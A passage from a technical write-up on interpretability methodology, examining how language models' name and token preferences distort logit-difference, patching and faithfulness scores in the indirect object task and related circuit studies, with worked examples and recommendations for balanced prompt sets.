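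A swap is therefore worth looking for before choosing a baseline, since some pairs that seem fixed have one. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A model might prefer the second because "He" is a far more common opening than "Cordelia". Changing "herself" to "himself" in both sentences reverses which one is grammatical, so the preference for "He" cancels when the scores for the two versions are averaged.

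Other answers can't exchange roles. On the milk prompt from TransformerLens, "Mary" outscored "them" by 2.84 logits, but a researcher can't swap the roles to find how much of that gap they explain, because no version of the prompt has "them" as the giver. The reference that worked best for Gwen and Paul would mislead here. Having Charlie give the milk after John and Mary go to the store removes the original behavior, but it also makes "them" a natural answer. A researcher can instead report the corrected score under several references to show how much the result depends on the choice.

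Holtzman and colleagues also describe scoring the question given each answer. If the prompt is "The bar closed because" and the possible endings are "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded", the researcher puts each reason first and measures the probability of "the bar closed" after it. The scored words are the same in both cases, so their frequency cancels without a baseline. This only works if the text still makes sense in reverse order.

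A logit difference of 3.8 could come from raising the IO's log probability, lowering the subject's, or both. Averaging over a role swap doesn't distinguish these cases, but a baseline can. Comparing each name's log probability with its value on the prompt with both names but no roles would show which one changed. The result still depends on the reference prompt, because replacing Paul with Charlie as the giver also changes how likely the model is to name anyone.

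## Balanced prompt sets and what averaging hides

A role swap cancels the model's preference between one pair of names. Circuit studies average over hundreds of prompts with many names, so researchers need the preferences to cancel across the whole set. They can assign names to roles at random and expect the preferences to roughly even out, or include every combination of names, roles and orders so that the preferences cancel exactly.

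### Random and exact balance

Suppose a model prefers "John" to "Mary" by 1.5 logits, and a researcher writes eight prompts with these names, flipping a coin each time to decide who receives the drink. The names will be split evenly, four prompts each, only 27% of the time. If John is the IO in six prompts and Mary in two, the preference adds 1.5 to six scores and subtracts 1.5 from the other two, which raises the mean by 1.5 × (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75. This error would average to zero over many such sets, but it can still distort the mean of the single set the researcher has.

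The leftover shrinks as the set grows. If name preferences have a typical size of s logits, the typical leftover in the mean of N prompts is s ÷ √N. The half-differences of the four TransformerLens pairs have a root mean square of about 1.2, and using that as s gives a typical leftover of 0.27 for 20 prompts, 0.085 for 200 and 0.02 for 3,000. A leftover of 0.085 is small next to a score of 3.5, but it could account for most of a 0.1 difference between two prompt sets.

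Exact crossing leaves nothing, even with four prompts, as long as the preference between the two names is equally strong in all four.

Recent circuit papers control the order of the names more tightly than the names themselves. Franco and colleagues sampled 100 prompts for each combination of 15 templates and two orders, 3,000 in all. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, also used both orders of 15 templates and drew two different names at random for each prompt. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, searched for circuits with 100 ABBA and 100 BABA prompts. Splitting the prompts equally between the two orders cancels a constant order preference exactly, but it cancels a name preference exactly only if each pair of names also appears with the roles reversed.

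Elimadi's set already comes close to this. Each prompt has a corrupted version that swaps the two names, and the method runs the model on both versions. Scoring each corrupted prompt against its own correct answer and including that score in the average would cancel the name preferences with little extra computation.

### A recipe for a crossed set

1. Choose pairs of single-token names before looking at any scores.
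2. Write four prompts for each pair, so that each name is the IO once in first place and once in second place.
3. Use the same sentence frame, place and object in all four prompts, and vary them only between pairs.
4. For each pair, compute the role effect, name preference, order preference and interaction, and report them alongside the mean score.
5. To estimate uncertainty, resample whole pairs and not single prompts.

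Fifty pairs give 200 prompts, as many as Elimadi used. The third step matters because changing the object can favor one name. If John receives milk and Mary receives a bone, the objects could cause a difference between their scores.

The average in the fourth step can mislead because the sign of a name preference depends on which name the researcher calls A. Preferences of +2 in one pair and −2 in another average to zero, so a mean near zero does not show that the preferences are small. The researcher should report their typical size or list them by pair. The interaction has the same problem, but the role effect and the order preference do not, because swapping the labels does not change them.

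The eight TransformerLens scores show why the resampling unit matters. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.48 for their mean, while using the four half-sums, in which the preferences cancel, gives 0.22. Resampling single prompts overstates the uncertainty here, but it can also understate it. If each of the four pairs filled 100 prompts with the same spread of scores, treating all 400 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.07, even though the differences between the four pairs would still leave an uncertainty of about 0.2. Neither figure is reliable with so few pairs.

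### Four crossings on Gemma 4

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) applies the four-prompt design to Gemma 4-e4b, a Google model. Each prompt contains two documents that disagree, such as an official guideline recommending "Agile" and a newer team update recommending "Waterfall", and then asks which to use. The four prompts combine both document orders with both ways of assigning the two words to the documents. The measure is the log-probability of one word minus that of the other, which equals their logit difference.

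The four contrasts correspond to the four terms used for the indirect object task, with the source of the recommendation replacing the grammatical role. The table gives averages over 13 word pairs. In these prompts, both the headers and the sentences indicate the source, and no cue phrase such as "is Agile" appears.

| Contrast | Corresponding term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer update over official guideline | Role effect | 1.054 | 0.907 to 1.258 |
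| First document over second | Order preference | 0.265 | 0.137 to 0.421 |
| One word over the other | Name preference | 0.003 | −0.135 to 0.165 |
| Residual | Interaction | 0.011 | −0.058 to 0.087 |

Changing which word the update recommends moves the preference by 2.1 logits, twice the first estimate, which multiplies the odds by about 8. The source therefore had about four times as much effect as the order.

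The model's word preferences cancel in the first two rows because of the algebra, whatever the third row contains. Fitch instead takes the 0.003 as proof that they canceled. That figure is an average over pairs with arbitrary labels, so it could be this small even if the model strongly preferred one word in every pair. Fitch's inclusion rule allowed preferences of up to 2 logits.

The order preference favored the first document in all ten conditions, but it ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 depending on the headers and wording. Fitch concludes that no single template can give a figure for the whole model.

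Fitch also describes a pilot without the crossing, in which word preferences created an artificial swing of 1.58 logits. Fitch calls this six times the position effect of 0.265 logits, but that effect is half the gap between the two orders. If the 1.58 is a full gap, it should be compared with 0.53, which makes the ratio about three. Fitch did not consider the pilot good enough to support the main claims, so the figure only roughly indicates how large a swing an unbalanced design can produce.

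Two of the 15 original pairs were excluded, one because "Roster" takes more than one token and the other, Spec/Brief, because its residual of 0.602 was above the limit of 0.5. Fitch points out that Spec/Brief was excluded in the same condition that supplies the main result, so the small residual there is partly a product of the exclusion rule. Putting the pair back changed the gap between the source and order effects only from 0.774 to 0.806.

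### Accuracy and probability under averaging

A balanced prompt set keeps name preferences from distorting the mean logit difference, but not accuracy or probability. Both are nonlinear functions of the score, so equal and opposite changes in the score do not produce equal and opposite changes in them. The table shows a role effect of 1 with name preferences of different sizes. Two-way probability is the IO's share of the probability the model gives to the two names, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).

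| Name preference | Scores for the two roles | Mean score | Accuracy | Mean two-way probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 3 and −1 | 1 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 5 and −3 | 1 | 50% | 0.52 |

A preference of 2 raises one score from 1 to 3, increasing its probability by 0.22, and lowers the other from 1 to −1, decreasing its probability by 0.46. Accuracy stays at 100% until the preference exceeds the role effect, then drops to 50%. Two models with the same role effect can therefore have accuracies of 100% and 50% on a balanced set.

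Conversely, models with different role effects can have the same accuracy. Two models with role effects of 2 and 4 would both score 100% if their token preferences were below 2. Elimadi compared circuits in two retrained versions of GPT-2 small, one trained to resist deliberate disturbances to its inputs. Elimadi treated the two as equally competent because both answered more than 99% of prompts correctly, but also computed logit differences, which are the better basis for matching the models.

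*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models update their beliefs as evidence arrives over a conversation, using the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. To remove any preference for a position, it runs each question with K options K times and averages the probabilities. Every option moves along one place each time, so it appears in each position exactly once. With five options this takes 5 runs, compared with 120 for every possible ordering.

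Their proposition assumes that position ℓ adds a fixed offset δ_ℓ to the probability of whatever option stands there:

observed probability = p(option) + δ_ℓ

In each run, the observed and true probabilities both sum to 1, so the offsets sum to zero. Across the K runs, each option receives every offset once, so the offsets cancel and the option's average observed probability equals p(option).

The proof is correct, but a real model may not satisfy the assumption. An option with a true probability of 0.95 and an offset of 0.10 would have an observed probability of 1.05, which is impossible. If position instead shifts the logits, the average of the probabilities is biased. Suppose the first of two options has a true probability of 0.90, and position adds 1 to the logit difference in one arrangement and subtracts 1 in the other. The observed probabilities are then 0.96 and 0.77, which average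 0.86. Averaging the logit differences and converting the result to a probability would recover 0.90.

Rotating the options also leaves most of them after the same neighbor. With five options, the second comes directly after the first in four of the five runs, so averaging the runs does not cancel a preference that depends on which option comes just before.

### A fixed answer that looks like indecision

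Two different models can both have a balanced mean of zero. One gives both names the same logit on every prompt. The other always gives the first name a logit 3 higher than the second, so its score is +3 on ABBA prompts and −3 on BABA prompts. Neither has a role effect, but the second model has an order preference of 3 logits, which cancels out in the mean.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem in tests of the values that chat models express. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each, labeled A and B, and collected 40 answers per dilemma, exchanging the labels in half of them. P is the share of answers that chose a given option. They then computed an index of how firmly each model commits:

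index = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

When the options are reversed on half the prompts, a model that always answers "B" chooses each option half the time, so P is 0.5 and the index is 0. An undecided model gets the same result. Won and colleagues call the first behavior "position lock" and compare it to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it. An examiner who reversed the options on half the papers would record the student's opinion as perfectly balanced.

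On all 18 dilemmas, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's most common letter stayed the same after the labels were swapped. Its index was 0.06, which looks like near-total indecision. When Won and colleagues let the model reason before answering, the share of dilemmas where the letter stayed the same fell to 22% and the index rose to 0.63. The change shows that the 0.06 came from a habit of choosing one letter and not from balanced values. Won and colleagues don't treat 0.63 as the model's true level of commitment, because the result depends on the test conditions.

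Their diagnostic has five steps:

1. Ask every question with the options in both arrangements.
2. Record whether the most common letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of such questions next to the index.
4. Don't interpret a low index until a comparison with chance has ruled out position lock.
5. If many questions are locked, also report the index for the others, as a figure for those questions only.

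The comparison with chance is necessary because an undecided model sometimes favors the same letter in both arrangements by luck. With 20 answers per arrangement, "A" and "B" each have a 0.412 probability of a majority, and a tie has probability 0.176. The probability of the same majority in both arrangements is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so chance alone would produce about 6 such cases in 18 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11, which is more than chance would easily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which Won and colleagues consider undetermined.

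Researchers who study the indirect object task can read the logits directly, so they don't need repeated answers or a chance level. They only need to report the order preference or separate scores for ABBA and BABA.

### Keeping only the correct prompts

Researchers often discard prompts that the model gets wrong, since these seem to reveal little about how it succeeds. This unbalances the prompt set, because the remaining prompts are more often those where the name preference favors the right answer. For example, if the role effect is 1 and the name preference is 2, a balanced pair of prompts scores 3 and −1. The filter removes the second prompt, so the mean rises from 1 to 3, which is the role effect plus the whole name preference.

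Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the distortion. If A is the quantity of interest and C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

mean of A after filtering − mean of A on all prompts = Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

In the example, the covariance is 1 and half the answers are correct, so the gap is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The formula holds for any model. Filtering leaves the average unchanged only when A and correctness are uncorrelated. If there are any errors, a logit difference is correlated with correctness, because its sign determines whether the answer counts as correct.

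Pan and Pan instead measured how often a model changes its answer appropriately after someone edits a step in its written reasoning. Keeping only the problems the model originally solved raised this rate in all four arithmetic tests, by 7.4 percentage points in the main one. They advise scoring every problem where possible, and reporting both rates when a study also needs the filtered one.

Filtering out the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong has little effect on the overall mean because errors are rare. Zhang and colleagues counted 884 errors in 100,000 prompts when comparing only the two names. If the scores on those prompts averaged −0.5, removing them would raise a mean of 3.56 by about 0.04. The effect can be large for a single pair of names. With Lisa as the subject and Katie as the IO, filtering would raise the mean score from 0.02 to almost 1 if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

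A stricter definition of success removes more prompts. Under the filter that Haklay and colleagues used, GPT-2 small passed on 92.5% of ABBA and 87.1% of BABA prompts, and Llama-3-8B on 71.7% and 73.4%. These rates are far below GPT-2 small's two-way accuracy, which suggests that the correct name had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. If so, the filter also favors sentences where the model expects a name. Because it removes different shares of the two orders, a balanced set would no longer be balanced after filtering. Haklay and colleagues analyzed the orders separately and used ABBA for their main results, which avoids the uneven mix but leaves any order preference in the score.

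If a study has to filter, it can drop all four prompts of a pair whenever the model fails any of them, so that name preferences still cancel within the remaining pairs. The result applies only to pairs whose role effect is strong enough to overcome the model's preferences, so it probably overstates the role effect for names in general.

Filtering also hides whether a circuit explains the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used mean ablation to test the original 26-head circuit and three circuits from automated searches. The circuits gave the same name as GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Because there were only two possible names, the circuits gave the correct one on most of the prompts that the model got wrong.

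Part of this gap could arise because errors tend to have small logit margins, so a small change in the logits can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equal margins, a gap remained for every circuit they tested on this task. They recommend sorting the prompts by whether the full model is right before testing any circuit, then reporting each group's size and agreement.

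## How token preferences enter patching and faithfulness scores

Researchers use the logit difference to compute a normalized patching score, which helps them decide which components matter, and a faithfulness score, which measures how well a circuit matches the model. They usually report both as percentages. A preference for one name can change both scores even if it is unrelated to how the model tells the IO from the subject.

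### When equal logits don't score 50%

When a researcher copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, the normalized patching score is

(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this formula with logit differences. The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. All three terms must be the logit of the clean prompt's right answer minus the logit of its wrong answer.

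Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the roles and the model has no preference between the names. The clean score might be 3.5 and the corrupted score −3.5. A patch that makes the two logits equal gives a patched score of 0, so the normalized score is 3.5 ÷ 7 = 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch like this may only have damaged the model, not restored half the behavior. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that pushes the output toward uniform lowers that probability and raises the logit difference.

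If the model does have a preference, the same damage can score more or less than 50%. For Dan and Sid, two of the eight TransformerLens scores, it depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean:

| Clean prompt | Clean score | Corrupted score | Normalized score when the logits are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan is IO | 1.720 | −5.281 | 5.281 ÷ 7.001 = 75% |
| Sid is IO | 5.281 | −1.720 | 1.720 ÷ 7.001 = 25% |

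The two results average 50%, so running the experiment in both directions and averaging removes the distortion. Scoring each run against its own right answer would not remove it, because with Dan as the clean answer, the denominator would be 1.720 − 5.281 = −3.561 and equal logits would score 148%.

The preference is the same in both runs. In the direction of Dan, the clean score is 3.50 − 1.78 and the corrupted score is −3.50 − 1.78, so the −1.78 cancels in the denominator of the normalized score. It also cancels in the numerator if the patch doesn't change it. For example, a patch that removed all information about the roles but kept the preference would give a score of −1.78, which normalizes to 50%. Distortion arises only when a patch also changes the preference, as a patch that makes the logits equal does.

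Checking each name's probability can expose this kind of damage. Suppose the corrupted run gives "John" 70% and "Mary" 4.5%, the reverse of the milk prompt. A uniform output over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give each name 0.002%. The logit difference would rise from −2.74 to 0, but the probability of "Mary" would fall by a factor of more than 2,000.

### What the corrupted prompt holds fixed

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Three kinds of corruption are common in this task:

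- A role swap replaces S2 with the other name.
- A new giver, such as Charlie, replaces S2 and leaves the first two names alone.
- Three new names replace all the original ones.

The table applies them to the invented model that scored 3.0 on Gwen and Paul. Each score is the logit of "Gwen" minus the logit of "Paul".

| | Role swap | New giver | Three new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency and sentence frame | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
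| Presence and order of the two names | Fixed | Fixed | Changed |
| Whether any name repeats | Fixed | Changed | Changed |
| Which name repeats | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Corrupted score | −4.6 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Clean − corrupted | 7.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Normalized score when the logits are equal | 61% | 21% | 25% |

The role swap and the new giver both isolate the role effect of 3.8, but the swap counts it twice. With a role swap, a component that only signals that some name repeats does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect. Patching from a prompt with a new giver would reveal the component, because no name repeats there.

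With three new names, the difference of 4.0 also includes 0.8 for the presence of the original names and −0.6 for their order. A component responsible only for the presence effect would score 0.8 ÷ 4.0 = 20%, even though it does nothing to help find the repeated name. However, a patch that damages the model is less likely to score well. If the model has no preference between the names, their logits are already equal in the corrupted run, so a patch that makes them equal scores 0%.

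"ABC" can refer to either of the last two. Wang and colleagues use it for three new names, while Mueller and colleagues use it in the MIB benchmark for a new giver. The benchmark defines its score as the gap between the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, but a prompt with a new giver has no right answer. If a researcher compared "Gwen" with "Charlie" instead of "Paul", the score would include the advantage "Gwen" has because it appears in the clean prompt and "Charlie" doesn't. A report of such a score should therefore state which wrong answer it uses.

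Zhang and Nanda's results show that patching with only one type of corruption can miss a major part of a circuit. They patched the output of each head in GPT-2 small over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference with a role swap, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they instead replaced S1 and the IO with random names and left S2 unchanged, they detected all three Name Mover Heads but none of the S-Inhibition Heads. They suggest that the first corruption traces the IO's identity or position, while the second shows where the model processes the names.

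### Random noise as a corruption

Another method adds random noise to a token's vector and needs no second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared noise at S2 with a role swap and found signs that noise both removes information and disrupts the circuit. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads placed 0.58 of their attention on the IO. The role swap kept this pattern but exchanged the names. Under noise, the heads attended almost equally to the IO (0.26) and S1 (0.21).

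Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads gave a normalized score of 1.04 after a role swap but only 0.49 after noise. One explanation is that the noise also reaches the Name Mover Heads by other routes, so repairing the S-Inhibition Heads only partly restores the score. Noise also made one Duplicate Token Head look harmful, although that head helps the model detect the repeated name on clean prompts.

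The direction of the error varies by task. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as those from replacing the subject with a similar one. On addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, token replacement gave results up to four times sharper. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable prompt exists. It also supplies a natural wrong answer. Because noise does not, they had to take the wrong answer from the replacement prompt to compute logit differences under noise.

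### Why probability can miss negative heads

Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, so restoring one should reduce the IO's probability. If the corrupted prompt has already brought that probability close to zero, it can't fall much further.

Zhang and Nanda found that measuring patching effects by probability can miss heads that are detected using the logit difference. After a role swap, the original indirect object (IO) had an average probability of 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. A head needed an effect below −0.027 to count as detected, and one of the two negative heads scored only −0.022. Using the logit difference, they detected both. With three new names, the IO's probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability but still detected both using the logit difference.

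A token prior makes this problem worse for some names than for others. If the model rarely predicts a name, its probability in the corrupted run starts lower, which further limits the measurable effect of a negative head. The same head could therefore pass the threshold on prompts with common names and fail on prompts with rare ones.

The choice of measure also affected where a fact seemed to be stored. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL and compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with the total effect at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference. With noise, the last token had the larger effect by probability (a ratio of 1.74), but the middle tokens did by logit difference (0.77).

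### Preferences that survive ablation

A name preference can remain during a faithfulness test because mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts. If a head raises the logit of "John" by 0.2 on every reference prompt, it still raises it by 0.2 after ablation.

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, leaving the embeddings, MLPs and normalization steps in place. Every circuit they tested therefore kept the normalization step that adds about 1 logit to "John" relative to "Mary", along with any name preference in the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them made the model fail.

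Even an empty circuit, with every head mean-ablated, would have a preference between the names. Without working heads, no information about the names in the prompt can reach the final position, so the output would be the same for every prompt with a given template. If that output favored "John" over "Mary" by 1 logit, the empty circuit would score +1 whenever John was the IO and −1 whenever Mary was. Its mean score could then be positive on a prompt set where John is the IO more often.

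### How an unbalanced set inflates faithfulness

Suppose a model has a role effect of 2 logits and a 1.5-logit preference for one name. A circuit recovers half of the role effect, and the ablation leaves the preference unchanged. On prompts where the favored name is the IO, the full model scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and the circuit scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The circuit's faithfulness is 2.5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 71%, although it recovers only 50% of the role effect.

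| Prompt set | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit | Circuit ÷ full model | After subtracting the empty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favored name is always IO | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 71% | 50% |
| Each name is IO equally often | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Other name is always IO | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −100% | 50% |

In the first set, the empty circuit has a faithfulness of 1.5 ÷ 3.5 = 43%. In the third set, the preference works against the circuit, so the circuit appears to do the opposite of the task.

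The last column uses the formula that Mueller and colleagues adopted for MIB:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit)

The normalized faithfulness score has the same form as the normalized patching score. If the researcher ablates components by inserting activations from a corrupted prompt, the empty circuit reproduces the corrupted run. Subtracting the empty circuit's score removes any token preference that is equally strong in the empty circuit, the circuit being tested and the full model, even if the prompt set is unbalanced. If a preference depends on heads outside the circuit, it may be weaker in the circuit than in the full model, and some of that difference will remain in the score.

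The gap between the full model and the circuit is 1 in all three rows, so a constant preference changes the percentage but not the gap. Wang and colleagues reported both, a gap of 0.46 and a faithfulness of 87%. Name preferences probably don't inflate their 87% much, because they drew the names at random and averaged over many prompts. These preferences would be less likely to average out in a test on a few hand-written prompts.

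### How ablation choices change the score

The 87% depends on other choices, such as the kind of ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with several kinds of ablation and measured faithfulness above 100% with some and below 0% with others.

| Change in method | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
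| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Insert activations from a single ABC prompt instead of an average | Lower, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Test on BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

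The method that best matches the original hypothesis ablates connections at specific token positions, since the circuit is defined in those terms. Miller and colleagues found that the method's median score was well above 100%, which they consider a concern. If the original researchers had used this method, they might have had less confidence in the circuit or included different connections.

Some of these effects may involve name preferences, although Miller and colleagues didn't test this. The original study averaged over only about seven ABC prompts per template. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of whichever name it copies, and it copies "Mary" in one of the seven. Replacing the head's output with its average then adds 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 to the "Mary" logit on every test prompt, so the ablation creates a small name preference. With 100 reference prompts and only one "Mary", it would add 0.03.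 These additions would raise the IO's logit on some prompts and the subject's on others, so they would mainly add noise and might not explain why the average rose.

Part of the difference between BABA and ABBA could come from a preference for the second name that remains after ablation. This preference would inflate faithfulness on BABA prompts, where the IO comes second, just as the name preference did in the 71% example. The circuit may also reproduce the model better on BABA prompts.

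The last row of the table involves dividing by small numbers. If the full model favors the IO by only 0.01 and the circuit favors it by 1, faithfulness on that prompt is 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A strong preference for the subject can bring the full model's score close to zero, so pairs such as Lisa and Katie are likely to produce extreme percentages. Dividing the mean circuit score by the mean full score avoids these outliers, but it can hide poor matches on individual prompts. Faithfulness across the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst-case performance as well as the average.

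### When the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same for every input. The connection appears essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but unnecessary when activations are inserted from another input, which preserves it.

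Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods on this model, and none fully recovered the reference circuit. The methods inserted activations from other inputs, but the reference circuit came from zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with one based on the same kind of ablation as the methods and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

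A token prior is constant in the same way. A component that supplies it can count as part of the circuit under zero ablation, while mean ablation leaves the prior in place. Mean ablation makes more sense for a claim about how the model tells the IO from the subject, but an account of everything that leads the model to write "John" would be incomplete without the prior.

The ablation also determines what score an empty circuit gets. In another experiment, Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options. With every component mean-ablated, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When the activations instead came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations pointed to the wrong sport. A circuit with 33% accuracy would therefore be no better than an empty circuit under mean ablation, but about 33 points better when the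 activations come from the other prompt.

### What later work adopted

Mueller and colleagues (2025) follow several of these recommendations in MIB. They use the logit difference and cite Zhang and Nanda for the choice. They also give every prompt a fixed set of corrupted versions because, as Miller and colleagues argued, the corrupted prompt partly defines the task.

MIB also separates two goals that are easy to confuse when there is only one faithfulness score. It measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarizes the results in two ways. The average faithfulness rewards circuits that do the task well, while the average distance from 100% rewards circuits that match the model. In GPT-2 small, a method that tested each connection separately had an average faithfulness of 230% when it selected the most helpful connections.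 When it selected the connections with the largest effects in either direction, the average distance from 100% was only 2 percentage points. A circuit without the negative heads can do the task better than the model and still explain the model poorly, as happened with DoubleIO prompts.

The ablation method also affects the benchmark's results. A fast approximate search found circuits in GPT-2 small that were on average 3 percentage points from 100% when it used activations from corrupted prompts, and 29 points when it used average activations. Random circuits were 75 points away. The benchmark tests every circuit with corrupted-prompt activations, which favors searches that use them too, so part of the 26-point gap comes from using different activations in the search and the test.

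### KL divergence counts every token

The logit difference ignores all but two tokens. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the full model's:

KL = sum over all tokens of P_model(token) × ln(P_model(token) ÷ P_circuit(token))

Heimersheim and Nanda note that Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence as a way to handle negative components. KL divergence penalizes any deviation from the model, including one that improves performance, so it penalizes a circuit that omits these components.

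KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all tokens, so it also reflects preferences unrelated to the names' roles. If a circuit's only error on the milk prompt is to raise the logit of "the" by 3, the logit difference doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.50.

Swapping the names' roles doesn't cancel name preferences in KL divergence. Suppose another circuit is perfect except that it lacks the 1-logit bias toward "John". The second row below is for a hypothetical mirrored milk prompt, where John is the IO and the two names' probabilities are exchanged.

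| IO | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2.74 | 3.74 | 0.016 |
| John | 2.74 | 1.74 | 0.116 |
| Average | 2.74 | 2.74 | 0.066 |

The average logit difference is the same for the model and the circuit, so it doesn't reflect the missing bias. KL divergence can't be negative, so the two errors add up. The second error is about seven times the first because the score weights each token by its probability, and "John" is a likely answer only in the second row. Penalizing the missing bias is useful if the researcher wants a circuit to reproduce the model's complete output. If the question is how the model tells the names apart, the circuit scores worse for leaving out something irrelevant.

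KL divergence doesn't reliably detect negative heads either. In Zhang and Nanda's role-swap experiment, it detected the same heads as the logit difference, including both negative heads. When they replaced S1 and the IO with random names, it detected the three Name Mover Heads but missed both negative heads, which the logit difference still detected.

### The case for the logit difference

Zhang and Nanda defend the logit difference because it leaves out of the circuit any heads that raise every name's logit equally. If patching changed such a head's output, a researcher who measured the indirect object's probability would count the head as part of the circuit.

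This argument doesn't apply to a component that always raises "John" by 1 more than "Mary". Testing the component on the role-swapped prompt as well would reveal this preference, because the component's contribution to the score would change sign.

The logit difference can't show which of the two names a patch affected, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each name separately and computing several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. Mueller and colleagues also use it, but they point out that no measure is perfect and that the choice of measure helps define the task.

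## Documented confounds in objects, pronouns, years and facts

A prompt for the indirect object task also mentions a place and an object, and the three-step algorithm uses neither. If changing the object changes the score, either the algorithm is incomplete or the score reflects something other than the choice between names. Researchers have found such effects in the indirect object task and in tasks involving code, years, facts and pronouns.

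### "The keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts covering eight objects: a drink, the keys, a book, the ball, the gift, a card, the bag and the flowers. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about the keys (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). No other object had a failure rate above 16.2%.

They looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here 24,576. Feature 17,491 differed most between failed and successful prompts, and its automatically generated label refers to cryptographic keys. They first hypothesized that "the keys" activates this unrelated meaning, which then disrupts the choice of name.

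However, the feature was active on 42 failed prompts and 3 successful ones, the same split as for the prompts about keys. Any feature that detects the word "keys" would correlate with failure in this set, whatever the cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks, and the hypothesis failed all of them:

- Removing the feature lowered accuracy on the keys prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two.
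- A classifier that used the raw activations predicted failure as well as one that used the 100 most relevant features. They scored 0.929 and 0.927 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- When they generated new prompts with five random seeds, feature 17,491 came out on top only once.

The behavior itself appeared in all five seeds. The failure rate on keys prompts ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%, with a mean of 85.2%, so the headline figure of 93.3% is the highest of the five. The first check removed only one feature in one layer, so several features together could still cause the failures.

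### A wrong name or another word?

The audit's greedy scoring counts both "John" and "the" as failures, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report which words the model produced. "The" is a plausible candidate because phrases like "the keys to the car" are common. As in the milk prompt example, a higher logit for "the" could turn a success into a failure without changing the logit difference.

The logits of three words on the same 45 prompts would distinguish the two explanations:

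| Explanation | IO compared with S | IO compared with "the" |
|---|---|---|
| "Keys" disrupts the choice between names | Logit difference falls to about 0 or below | Need not change much |
| "Keys to" makes "the" more likely | Logit difference stays near 3.5 | "The" scores higher |

Rewording the prompt would be another test. One of the original templates names the object early and ends with "decided to give it to". A version such as "When Mary and John got the keys at the store, John decided to give them to" keeps the word but breaks up the phrase. If the failures disappeared, the phrase would be the likely cause.

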